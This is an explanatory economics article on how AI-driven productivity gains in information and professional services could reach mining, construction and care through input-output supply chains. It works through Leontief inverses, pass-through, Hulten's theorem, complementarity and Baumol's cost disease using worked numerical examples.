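# Does AI automation in information and professional services spread to mining, construction and care through supply chains?

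## The question and how input-output tables are read

Industries buy from one another. A mine buys explosives and legal advice, a nursing home buys electricity and payroll software, and a builder buys cement. When one industry finds a cheaper or better way to do its work, some of the benefit can reach industries that changed nothing themselves. Economists have studied this effect for steam engines, electric motors and computers, and are now studying it for artificial intelligence (AI). In surveys, AI use is concentrated in information, finance and professional services, where people do much of their work on screens. Mining, construction and care businesses use it much less, but they buy software, engineering, accounting and data services, so the effects of automation at their suppliers could reach them through the supply chain.

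When a builder puts up a house, an engineering practice calculates the loads and draws the plans, and a software firm supplies the program the builder uses to schedule crews and order materials. If both suppliers hand much of their work to AI, the builder still buys plans and software and still pours concrete with the same crews. The change could nevertheless make the builder more productive, or make the house cheaper or better for the household that buys it. That depends on how much of the builder's costs go to engineers and software firms, whether those suppliers cut their prices or keep the savings, and whether better plans change anything on the building site.

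### The accounting terms

The engineers' plans are an *intermediate input* to the house, meaning a good or service that a business buys and uses up in production. A business's *gross output* is its total sales, and its *value added* is those sales minus the cost of its intermediate inputs. Suppose the builder sells the house for $400,000, excluding the land, after spending $220,000 on timber, cement, plans and other intermediate inputs. Its gross output is $400,000 and its value added is $180,000, which covers wages, taxes on production and profit.

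Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over all industries. Adding up gross output instead would count the plans twice, once when the engineers sell them and again in the price of the house. In 2009, US gross output was $24.8 trillion and GDP was $14.1 trillion (Streitwieser 2011, *Measuring the Nation's Economy*).

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per unit of labour, equipment, buildings and intermediate inputs combined. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they subtract the growth of an industry's inputs (each weighted by its share of costs) from the growth of its output and call the remainder TFP growth. If builders put up 3 percent more houses with 2 percent more of every input, their TFP has grown by about 1 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles GDP, publishes the data for this calculation jointly with the Bureau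 of Labor Statistics (BLS). The edition released in April (BEA 2026) covers 1997 to 2024.

A *general-purpose technology* is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Such a technology can reach a builder directly, when the builder adopts it, or through suppliers that have adopted it. Input-output tables describe the supplier route.

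### Reading a table

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry and how much it sells to final users (households, governments, foreign buyers and businesses making investments). The economist Wassily Leontief built the first modern ones for the United States, covering 1919, 1929 and 1939. The most important part for studying supply chains is the *use table*, which statisticians sometimes call a recipe because each column lists the ingredients of one industry's output. *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts* (Horowitz and Planting, 2006) gives the example of commercial bakeries, whose column lists the dollar amounts of flour, eggs and yeast they use.

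The table below condenses the 2009 use table in Streitwieser's primer. It divides the whole economy into four groups, one of which combines mining and construction with farming.

| Billions of dollars, 2009 | Bought by agriculture, mining and construction | Bought by manufacturing | Bought by services | Bought by government | Bought by final users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, mining and construction products | 106 | 533 | 180 | 89 | 924 | 1,832 |
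| Manufactured goods | 380 | 1,475 | 684 | 307 | 1,615 | 4,462 |
| Services | 383 | 901 | 4,641 | 804 | 9,212 | 15,940 |
| Government products | 0.1 | 2 | 68 | 12 | 2,479 | 2,561 |
| All intermediate inputs | 870 | 2,938 | 5,642 | 1,237 | | |
| Value added | 911 | 1,585 | 9,700 | 1,923 | | |
| Gross output | 1,781 | 4,522 | 15,342 | 3,159 | | |

*Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding, and the intermediate totals include small items such as scrap and certain imports.*

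Each row shows a sector's sales. The services row includes $383 billion sold to agriculture, mining and construction, $901 billion sold to manufacturers, and $9.2 trillion sold to final users. In the top row, $924 billion went to final users, including $736 billion of private investment. That investment includes new houses, because the accounts treat a household's purchase of a new house as investment.

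Each column of the table shows an industry group's purchases. Farms, mines and builders together bought $106 billion of one another's products, $380 billion of manufactured goods and $383 billion of services. With a few small items, their intermediate inputs came to $870 billion. Subtracting that from their gross output of $1,781 billion leaves $911 billion of value added, of which $487 billion went to employees. The value added of all four groups sums to GDP, $14,119 billion.

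The row total for a group's products ($1,832 billion) differs from the column total for the industry ($1,781 billion) because businesses also make products outside their main line. A companion *make table* shows what each industry produces. In 2009, for instance, US computer and electronics manufacturers produced $322 billion of computers and electronics and $14 billion of services.

Dividing each entry in a column by the total at its foot turns dollars into *direct requirements*, the number of cents of each input that an industry buys per dollar of its own output. For services bought by agriculture, mining and construction the sum is 383 ÷ 1,781, or 21.5 cents. BEA writes the ratio as *a*ᵢⱼ, the amount of input *i* that industry *j* needs for one dollar of output. (Streitwieser's published figure is 21.6 cents, because BEA first moves some side products, such as meals sold by hotels, to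 the industry that mainly makes them.)

*Direct requirements* count only immediate suppliers, while *total requirements* also count indirect ones. BEA's *Input-Output Accounts* (2021) gives the example of a baker who relies directly on a miller for flour and indirectly on the farmer who grew the wheat. Building a house works the same way. The builder pays an engineer for plans, and the price of the windows includes what their manufacturer paid engineers, accountants and software firms.

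The 2009 figures allow one step of this by hand, if one treats each product as coming entirely from its main industry. A dollar of output from farms, mines and builders took 21.6 cents of services directly. It also took 21.3 cents of manufactured goods, and manufacturers needed about 20 cents of services per dollar of their own output, which adds another 4.3 cents. The services themselves took 30 cents of other services per dollar, adding 6.5 cents, and the group's purchases from itself add a little over 1 cent. So the next link back contributes about 12 cents on top of the 21.6. Further links contribute less and less. If **A** is the full grid of direct requirements, the sum of all the rounds is

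**I** + **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹

where **I** stands for the dollar of final output itself. Economists call the right-hand side the *Leontief inverse*. For computers and electronics in 2009 the total came to 1.786, so that delivering $1 billion of them to final users took about $1.8 billion of production across the economy.

These sums assume that if demand for a product rises by 50 percent, every input to it also rises by 50 percent, which Horowitz and Planting call proportionality. This is questionable when a technology is changing prices. A builder facing much cheaper engineering might buy more of it, or use it to save on steel, and fixed proportions rule that out. The entries are also in dollars, so a builder who pays a quarter less for the same plans looks the same as one who orders a quarter fewer plans. The table records only what businesses buy from others,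 so if the builder employs its own engineer, the salary is part of the builder's value added and doesn't appear in the engineering row. A crane, or a software licence that will last for years, counts as investment and is also missing from the builder's column.

### Who compiles the tables

BEA updates the US tables every year in late September. Its guide to the interactive tables lists four levels of detail, with 15, 71, 138 or 402 industry groups. The finest level generally exists only for years ending in 2 or 7, because it draws on the Economic Census, a survey of businesses that the US Census Bureau conducts every five years. BEA released the 2017 benchmark tables on 28 September 2023. If that lag holds, the 2027 benchmark will appear around 2033.

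Between censuses, BEA relies on annual surveys and tax records. Its latest update (BEA 2026), published on 30 September, revised the figures from the start of 2021 to early 2026. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) listed the new data as business tax returns for 2023 and 2023 results from a Census survey that replaces several older ones. Tax data for 2024 were not yet available. The most recent columns, where any effect of AI would have to appear, are therefore based on less complete data than the 2017 benchmark.

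Price indexes are another weak spot. Statisticians need them to tell whether spending fell because fees were lower or because clients bought less. In the same preview, BEA announced new methods for converting household spending on legal services, software and investment advice into quantities. The old index for legal services had shown erratic changes that BEA could not corroborate. These indexes cover household purchases, and business purchases have their own, but defining a unit of legal advice is also difficult when the client is a mining company.

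International tables link the purchases of industries in different countries, so the German construction industry's use of American software has its own cell. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles one set. *Development of OECD Inter-Country Input-Output Database and related indicators, 2025 edition* (Yamano, Webb and colleagues, 2026) documents a version that covers 50 industries in 80 economies for every year from 1995 to 2022. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes a set called FIGARO, which covers 64 industries from 2010 to 2023. Both sets are useful for broad comparisons, but the OECD's industry categories are coarse, with all professional, scientific and technical work, from law to veterinary services, on a single line.

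### What "spreading" can mean

People who say that AI gains spread to construction may have quite different things in mind, and the house chain separates them.

The builder may pay less for the plans. Suppose the engineering practice charged $20,000 before automating and charges $15,000 for the same plans afterward. The builder saves 1.25 percent on the $400,000 house, and competition may lead it to pass some of that on to the household. The builder's TFP does not change, because the same house still takes the same plans, crew and cement. The accounts record the productivity gain under engineering and the builder's share of it as a lower input price.

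The builder may instead become more productive. If the automated plans show, before the crew arrives, that a drainpipe runs through a beam, the crew doesn't lose two days tearing out work. Each house then takes fewer hours and less material, so the builder's own TFP rises, even if the engineers charge the same as before.

Or the builder may just get more work, because a software firm with a growing AI business needs data centres built. The extra orders raise the construction industry's sales and appear in construction's row of the table, but they don't in themselves make building cheaper or more efficient. If the data centres compete with houses for the same electricians, the household could even pay more.

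A rise in construction output after 2022 would fit any of these explanations. Input prices, TFP and orders have to be checked separately, because a study that finds a change in one has not shown a change in the others.

### The industries under study

The supplying industries are information, finance, and professional, scientific and technical services. US statistics classify each workplace by its main activity, using the North American Industry Classification System. In the Census Bureau's *Sector 51--Information*, the information sector includes software publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Software written for one client falls under professional services. The Census Bureau's *Sector 54--Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* also lists law, accounting, architecture, engineering, consulting, research and advertising there. Finance covers banks,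 insurers and investment firms.

The receiving sectors are mining, construction and care. BLS's mining sector, *Mining, Quarrying, and Oil and Gas Extraction*, also includes oil and gas wells, quarries, and the crushing and washing normally done at the mine. A firm that maps rock formations with seismic instruments belongs to professional services, while a contractor that drills test wells or takes core samples belongs to mining. A firm that both designs and builds counts as a construction firm, so if its designers start to use AI, that is adoption within construction rather than spread through a supply chain.

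Care means nursing and residential care, home care and social assistance. The homes covered by BLS's *Nursing and Residential Care Facilities* employed about 3.5 million people in October 2026. BLS's *Social Assistance* includes child day care, vocational rehabilitation and emergency relief. The Census Bureau classifies help with housework and company for elderly people as social assistance, but puts home nursing under outpatient health care, with doctors' offices. Hospitals buy and employ on a different scale and serve only as a comparison. The OECD tables merge hospitals, residential care and social work into one industry, so they can't be used for that comparison, and the evidence on what care buys has to come mostly from national tables.

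## Theory: how a supplier's productivity gain reaches its customers

A lower price for building plans is the easiest to calculate of the ways AI gains could reach a builder, because simple arithmetic connects an industry's price to its costs and its TFP. Economists apply that arithmetic to every industry at once to find the effect at the far end of a supply chain. The result depends heavily on whether suppliers cut their prices when their costs fall.

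### The price equation

Take an engineering practice that just covers its costs, counting a normal return to its owners as one of them. Its revenue equals what it spends on labour, on capital (computers and offices) and on intermediate inputs. Revenue is price times quantity, so it grows at roughly the growth rate of the price plus the growth rate of the quantity, and the same goes for spending on each input. Weighting each input by its share of total cost gives

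price growth + output growth = average growth of input prices + average growth of input quantities

Since TFP growth is output growth minus the average growth of input quantities, rearranging gives

**price growth = average growth of input prices − TFP growth**

If the practice's wages, rents and software prices rise by 3 percent on average and its TFP rises by 5 percent, it can charge 2 percent less for a set of plans and still cover its costs.

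Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, apply this equation to the industry accounts that BEA and BLS publish. They split capital into five types, labour into workers with and without a bachelor's degree, and intermediate inputs into energy, materials and services. They attribute to TFP any part of an industry's price change that input prices don't explain. One limitation of the data is that BEA assumes every industry pays the same price for a given input. If engineers gave discounts to banks but not to builders, the accounts would show the same price change for both.

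Statisticians also count whatever revenue remains after wages, taxes and purchases as capital income, so the equation holds even for an industry with large profits. When a supplier automates and keeps the saving, its TFP rises in the accounts, but the recorded price of its capital also rises by enough to cancel the effect of higher TFP on its price.

### Solving it for every industry at once

What the engineers charge depends on what software firms charge, and software firms buy legal, accounting and technical services themselves. One therefore has to solve for all the prices together. Let **p** be the list of price changes, one for each industry, and **t** the list of TFP growth rates. If the costs of labour and capital stay fixed,

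**p** = **A**ᵀ**p** − **t**, and so **p** = −(**I** − **A**ᵀ)⁻¹**t**

**A** is again the grid of direct requirements. The superscript T swaps the grid's rows and columns, so each industry's purchases run along a row instead of down a column. The inverse is the Leontief inverse, which this time adds up cost savings along the supply chain. *Production Networks* (Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019), a survey of the field, derives the same solution from a model of competitive industries. It expresses every price relative to the wage, so a 3 percent fall in a product's price means that an hour's pay buys about 3 percent more of it, whatever happens to wages and prices in dollars.

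An invented economy with three industries shows the mechanics.

| Cents per dollar of output | Services | Materials | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from services | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Bought from materials | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Value added | 75 | 50 | 57 |

Suppose AI raises TFP in services by 20 percent and changes nothing in the other two industries. (All the percentages in this example are logarithmic, because logarithmic changes add up exactly. A 20 percent log gain means about 22 percent more output from the same inputs, and for small changes the difference hardly matters.) Writing *s*, *m* and *c* for the price changes in services, materials and construction, the price equations are

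*s* = 0.20*s* + 0.05*m* − 20

*m* = 0.10*s* + 0.40*m*

*c* = 0.08*s* + 0.35*m*

From the middle line, *m* is one sixth of *s*. Putting that into the top line gives *s* = −25.3, and then *m* = −4.2 and *c* = −3.5. Service prices fall by more than 20 percent because service firms buy from one another, so each also gains from the others' savings.

Builders spend 8 cents of each dollar on services, so the direct effect is 8 percent of 25.3, or 2.0 points. Materials makers spend only 10 cents of each dollar on services, but builders buy so much from them that materials add another 1.5 points. The total of 3.5 points is about $14,000 on the $400,000 house.

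If firms adjust one step at a time, the saving reaches customers gradually. In the first step after the service firms cut their prices by 20 percent, builders' costs fall by 1.6 percent. In the second, they fall by another 1.0 percent, mostly because materials makers have now passed on their own first saving. All the later steps together lower costs by about 0.9 percent more.

### Why construction's own TFP stays the same

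As with the cheaper house plans earlier, construction's own TFP does not change here. Suppose that each industry keeps the same number of workers and that builders keep spending the same share of their revenue on each input. Builders then buy 25.3 percent more services, because services are 25.3 percent cheaper, and 4.2 percent more materials. Weighted by cost shares, their inputs grow by 0.08 × 25.3 + 0.35 × 4.2, or 3.5 percent. Their output also grows by 3.5 percent, so construction's TFP growth is zero.

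Construction's real value added is also unchanged, because the extra output only matches the extra inputs. Gross output per worker, however, is up by 3.5 percent. The gain would therefore show up only in prices, not in construction's TFP or its contribution to real GDP.

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, distinguished the productivity change that originates in an industry from the impact of productivity change on that industry. He called this impact, the resulting growth in what the industry delivers to final users, the *effective rate* of productivity change. He compared the distinction to the difference between a sales tax's legal rate and the burden on each party after prices adjust. In the example, construction's own rate is zero and its effective rate is 3.5 percent.

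### Hulten's theorem

Hulten also showed how to add up these gains across the economy. An industry's *Domar weight*, which Evsey Domar proposed in 1961, is its gross output divided by GDP. According to Hulten's theorem, when TFP grows in one industry, GDP grows by that industry's TFP growth times its Domar weight.

In the example, final users might spend 70 percent of their money on services, 10 percent on materials and 20 percent on construction. Service firms then sell 0.94 dollars of services for every dollar of GDP, 0.70 to final users and 0.24 to other businesses. The theorem gives a GDP gain of 0.94 × 20 percent, or 18.8 percent. The price cuts that final users receive add up to the same total, with 17.7 points from services, 0.4 from materials and 0.7 from construction. The benefit that reaches households through cheaper buildings is therefore small, even though the example assumes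 a very large productivity gain.

Domar weights add up to more than one: 1.5 in the example and about 1.76 in the US figures for 2009. Hulten's explanation is that some of an industry's extra output goes to final users, and the rest goes to other industries as inputs, which raises their output too.

Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, thought this magnification "more illusory than real", because one can write the same total as a weighted sum or a weighted average, depending on how one measures each industry's productivity. In the example, TFP in services grows by 20 percent measured against gross output, and by 26.7 percent measured against value added, which is three quarters as large. Multiplying 26.7 percent by the industry's share of GDP (0.705) again gives 18.8 percent, now as a weighted average, because shares of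 GDP add up to one. This is a good reason not to describe supply chains as creating extra growth out of nothing. It doesn't affect the prices, though, and the builder's customers still pay 3.5 percent less.

The effect of a small productivity gain on GDP depends on the industry's size, not its place in the supply chain. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi explain that a competitive economy already has its workers and materials where they are worth most, so moving a few of them after a small gain adds next to nothing beyond the extra output itself, valued at its price. The theorem is exact only for small changes. A very large gain can change the Domar weights, particularly when inputs are complements (buyers can't easily use more of one in place of another).

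The basic theorem also leaves out time. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, extend it to an economy where industries buy one another's products as investment. They split each Domar weight into a part that raises consumption immediately and a part that raises it later, through a larger stock of buildings and equipment. In their calibration to US data, the later part makes up 93 percent of the weight for construction and 10 percent for food and accommodation.

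Over three years, they find that productivity gains in goods-producing industries add more to GDP than gains in services, although goods are less than a third of the economy. This is some reason to doubt that automation in services alone would have much lasting effect. But the later effect of a gain also depends on who buys from the industry that improved, so a gain in engineering or software that makes buildings cheaper would keep lowering the cost of investment in other industries. The three-industry example doesn't include this effect because it has no investment.

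### Supply shocks and demand shocks

Economists call an industry's customers, and their customers in turn, *downstream* of it, and its suppliers *upstream*. A productivity gain is a supply shock, and Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) describe how such shocks spread from an industry to its immediate customers and then further downstream. They were explaining how trouble in one industry can cause swings in the whole economy, but the mechanism works the same way for productivity gains.

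In the benchmark model, a productivity gain does not spread upstream to an industry's own suppliers, mainly because the model assumes an *elasticity of substitution* of one. This elasticity measures how readily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change. When it equals one, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, buyers use 1 percent more of an input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent, so their spending shares stay the same.

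In the three-industry example, service firms sell 25.3 percent more at prices 25.3 percent lower, so their revenue stays the same relative to wages. They therefore spend as much on materials as before. Materials makers sell more only because cheaper services have lowered the price of materials.

The result also requires that doubling all inputs doubles output, that labour is the only basic resource, and that workers can work equally well in any industry. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi show that, under these assumptions, an industry's price depends only on its own productivity and its suppliers', not on its customers'.

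Supply chains often run in circles, which makes it hard to see whether a productivity gain travels downstream, from supplier to customer, or upstream. *Networks and the Macroeconomy* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2015) separates the two directions with an example of three industries. Industry 1 buys from industry 2, which buys from industry 3, which buys from industry 1. A productivity gain in industry 3 raises output in industry 1. Because industry 1 supplies industry 3, this could look like an upstream effect. But if the link between industries 2 and 3 is cut, the gain no longer affects industry 1, even though industry 3 still buys from industry 1 as before. The gain had therefore reached industry 1 downstream, through industry 2.

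Demand shocks travel in the opposite direction, from customers to their suppliers. If a software firm orders a data centre, the builder needs more cement, steel and engineering. In the example, an extra $100 of construction orders raises sales by about $60 for materials makers and $17.50 for service firms, counting every round of purchases.

The second figure also explains the earlier fall in builders' prices. Builders need 17.5 cents of services, directly and indirectly, per dollar of output, so a 20 percent productivity gain in services lowered their price by 3.5 percent (20 × 0.175). The same entry in the Leontief inverse measures both how much construction prices fall when services become more productive and how much services sales rise when demand for construction grows.

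In the benchmark, producers can expand at constant cost, so extra demand does not change prices and the builder's other customers are unaffected. If electricians are scarce, the extra demand does raise prices. The orders also have to be paid for. Acemoglu and colleagues model government spending, where the taxes that finance it reduce what households buy and so offset part of the gain to suppliers.

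The model's assumptions are simple, but there is some evidence for it. The same three economists defend the unit elasticity by pointing out that the US input-output table has been fairly stable over time, as it would be if spending shares stayed fixed. In US manufacturing between 1991 and 2009, they also found a pattern broadly like the one the model predicts.

The effects of the 2011 earthquake in Japan fit the benchmark less neatly. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2016) found in *Supply Chain Disruptions* that the disruption spread to the suppliers of stricken firms as well as to their customers. This can happen when elasticities are above or below one, because customers who change their purchases of one input also change their purchases of others. The benchmark may fit software adoption better, since adoption is gradual and an earthquake halts production abruptly, but that is a guess.

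Lower prices may also create new supply links. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi describe a model by Acemoglu and Azar in which each industry chooses which others to buy from. When one supplier becomes more productive, industries downstream have more reason to adopt a wider range of inputs. For example, a small builder who sketches layouts by hand might start to pay for structural modelling once it is cheap enough. A calculation based on last year's input-output table would leave out this new purchase.

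### When suppliers keep part of the saving

*Pass-through* is the share of a supplier's cost saving that reaches its customers as a lower price. The calculations so far use 100 percent, which strong competition should produce. Many software and professional firms charge a large *markup*, the gap between their price and the cost of serving one more client.

A supplier with a high markup can still pass a productivity gain on to its customers. Suppose a scheduling program costs its maker $100 a year to supply and sells to a builder for $150. If AI cuts the cost to $80 and the firm keeps its 50 percent markup, the price falls to $120, the same 20 percent drop as the cost. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi show that in the unit-elastic model, fixed percentage markups do not change how productivity gains spread. If the firm instead holds its price at $150, its markup rises to 87.5 percent and the builder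 saves nothing.

Hulten's theorem fails even when markups are fixed, because markups make an industry's sales a poor guide to its importance. *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) illustrates this with a chain in which each producer only transforms the product of the one before. Suppose engineers start the chain and a builder finishes it, adding a 25 percent markup. When the household pays $100, the engineers receive $80, so their Domar weight is 0.8. Under the theorem, a 10 percent productivity gain in engineering should raise output by 8 percent, but it raises output by 10 percent because every house is made entirely from the engineers' work.

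Baqaee and Farhi correct this by weighting industries by their share of costs instead of sales, and by adding a term for workers who move between firms with high and low markups. In their chain, a higher markup moves income from wages to profits without reducing output. So a supplier that keeps its savings may still raise GDP, even though its customers gain nothing from the lower cost.

Why would a firm raise its markup when its costs fall? The law article *Using the Economics of the Pass-Through in Proving Antitrust Injury* works through the textbook case of a single seller facing a straight-line demand curve. If the seller's unit cost is *c* and customers buy *a* − *bp* units at price *p*, its profit is (*a* − *bp*)(*p* − *c*), less any fixed costs, and the most profitable price is

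*p* = *a*/2*b* + *c*/2

Each dollar off the cost takes 50 cents off the price. In percentage terms, the price falls by less than half as much as the cost. On the $150 program, a $20 saving lowers the price by $10, so a 20 percent fall in cost produces a 6.7 percent fall in price.

The results of the three-industry example change a good deal if pass-through is one half, meaning that prices fall by half the percentage that costs do. The top equation becomes *s* = ½(0.20*s* + 0.05*m* − 20). In the last column of the table below, materials makers and builders also pass on only half of their savings.

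| Fall in price, percent | Full pass-through | Service firms pass on half | Every industry passes on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 25.3 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Materials | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Construction | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

When only the service firms keep part of their savings, construction prices fall by less than half as much as before, because the service firms also save less on what they buy from one another. When all firms keep part of their savings, the price cut shrinks at each step. Builders' costs fall by 1.1 percent and house prices by 0.6 percent, about $2,300 on the $400,000 house. The reduction is greatest in long supply chains, so the indirect savings through materials nearly vanish.

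Half is a plausible figure. Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2018), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices*, studied Belgian manufacturers, using the prices of imported inputs to isolate changes in each firm's costs. When a typical firm's costs changed and its competitors' prices did not, it passed on about 60 percent of the change. Small firms passed on all of it, while large firms, roughly those with 100 or more workers, passed on a little under half and made most of the sales.

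A typical firm also changed its price by about 4 percent when its competitors changed theirs by 10 percent. This matters a lot when many suppliers adopt the same technology. Suppose every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 10 percent, passes on half of its own saving and matches half of its rivals' price cuts. The firms first cut their prices by 5 percent, then respond to each other's cuts with a further 2.5 percent, then 1.25, and so on until prices have fallen by the full 10 percent. Amiti and colleagues show that pass-through is complete when the cost change is the same for every firm.

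If that holds for services, an engineering practice that automates before its rivals can keep much of the saving, and builders benefit once those rivals automate too. The evidence comes from factories, and the analysis leaves out the entry and exit of firms, so it is uncertain how well it applies to law, accounting or software.

The reasoning also assumes that all suppliers eventually get the technology. Grassi (2018), in *IO in I-O*, models industries dominated by a few large firms that know their choices affect the market. If one of them becomes more productive, the industry's average costs fall, which lowers the price. But the firm also gains market share and can charge a higher markup, which pushes the price back up. In a version subtitled *Competition and Volatility in Input-Output Networks*, both effects reach the industry's customers through their input costs. A builder who can choose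 among dozens of local engineering practices is probably better placed to benefit than one who depends on a single firm's scheduling program.

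## Theory: why slow industries can hold back the gain

Houses need concrete, and more drawings don't replace it. Engineering and concrete are therefore *complements*, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. The benchmark model sets this elasticity to one, which keeps spending shares fixed but implies that, with enough plans, the builder could put up any number of houses with the same crew and the same cement. When inputs are complements, the gain from improving only one of them has a ceiling.

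### The ceiling

Suppose a builder gets *x* times as much of one input and no more of anything else. If the input's share of costs is *s* at the start and the elasticity of substitution is σ, the standard constant-elasticity formula multiplies the builder's output by

[(1 − *s*) + *s* · *x*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the expression simplifies to 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*x*). As *x* grows, *s*/*x* shrinks towards zero, so output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Builders in the three-industry example spend 8 cents of each dollar on services, so an unlimited supply of services would multiply their output by 1/0.92, a gain of 8.7 percent. For other elasticities below one, the limit is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

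| Services available to the builder | Output gain, elasticity 0.2 | Output gain, elasticity 0.5 | Output gain, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Ten times as much | 2.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| A hundred times as much | 2.1% | 8.6% | 44.5% |
| Unlimited | 2.1% | 8.7% | no ceiling |

The table holds crews and materials fixed. If services became free, the builder could also spend the saved 8 cents on more crews and materials. The cost of a house could then fall by up to 15 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and up to 10 percent with an elasticity of 0.2. A builder who couldn't substitute at all would save 8 percent.

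The elasticity of substitution makes little difference when price changes are modest. In the three-industry example, the fall in service prices directly cut builders' costs by 2.0 percent with an elasticity of one, and would cut them by 1.9 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. But if services became 99 percent cheaper, builders' costs would fall by 31 percent with an elasticity of one and by only 14 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. So the elasticity matters most to people who expect AI to make some services almost free.

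### Weights that change

Complementarity also limits Hulten's theorem, which multiplies an industry's productivity gain by its Domar weight to estimate the gain for the whole economy. Baqaee and Farhi (2017) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that Walmart and US electricity production each have a Domar weight of around 4 percent. The theorem therefore implies that the same productivity loss in either would do equal damage to the economy, which is hard to believe.

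Their correction lets the weight change as productivity does. If an industry has Domar weight λ and its TFP rises by *a* (in logarithms), then

GDP growth ≈ λ*a* + ½ · (change in λ per unit of *a*) · *a*²

This amounts to multiplying the gain by the average of the weights before and after. With an elasticity of one, the weight doesn't change, so the extra term is zero. With complements, buyers don't increase their purchases enough to make up for the lower price, so spending on the improved industry falls and its weight shrinks. In the three-industry example, a fixed weight of 0.94 gave a GDP gain of 18.8 percent. If the weight fell to 0.88 as services got cheaper, the average would be 0.91 and the gain 18.2 percent.

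A shortage of an essential input reduces output by more than the uncorrected theorem predicts, because buyers keep paying for the input when it is scarce. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.23 percent under the uncorrected theorem. By the same logic, a long software outage would hurt builders more than an equally large improvement in software would help them.

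This applies to whole industries rather than single firms. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry are usually substitutes for one another. One engineering practice that automates early can take clients from its rivals and become more important, but when all of them automate, builders still need only a limited amount of engineering.

Industries that don't become more productive take up a growing share of the economy, an effect known as *Baumol's cost disease*, which William Baumol described in 1967. A night shift in a nursing home takes about as many hours of work as it did decades ago. If wages rise because other industries are becoming more productive, the home has to pay more to keep its staff, and its price rises relative to that of software. Families still need the care, so it takes a growing share of their spending.

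Overall productivity growth then slows even if it doesn't slow in any single industry. Suppose half of all spending goes to industries whose productivity grows by 3 percent a year and half to industries where it doesn't grow. The average is 1.5 percent. When the stagnant industries reach 70 percent of spending, the average falls to 0.9 percent. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift lowered cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year.

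Baumol's cost disease makes spending shares hard to interpret. If AI makes office services much cheaper, construction and care should take up a larger share of GDP, whether or not they gained anything from their suppliers.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks *weak links*. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones gives the example of a pocket device that has about 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the early 1970s but has not made its owner 100 million times richer.

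Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model and fit it to US data. In their March version, output requires a fixed list of tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms automate a task when that becomes cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. To support this low value, they cite studies that mostly put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. The capital-labour elasticity should be an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent despite far more computing power, whereas an elasticity above one would have pushed the share up.

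Their growth accounting starts from a result that sounds wrong at first: switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to TFP at the moment of the switch. Firms switch when the two cost the same, so the benefit comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. This leads to

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

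For US private business from 1950 to 2023, they put TFP growth at 1.2 percent a year, baseline growth at no more than −0.1 percent and capital's share at 0.35. This implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. This is a strong reason not to expect much growth from better software that only does tasks already automated.

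The weakest part of the accounting is its measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The industries they study separately are farming, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software, so the accounting has no direct evidence on mining, construction or care.

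Jones and Tonetti then ask what unlimited software would be worth. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so the ceiling formula gives a gain of about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and 0.9 percent with 0.3. They get 18 percent for all the work that a person with a computer could do remotely, which they take to be a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes Jones's later essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, where cognitive labour is half of all inputs and the gain is 19 percent. The formula gives the same gain for that share if the elasticity is 0.2.

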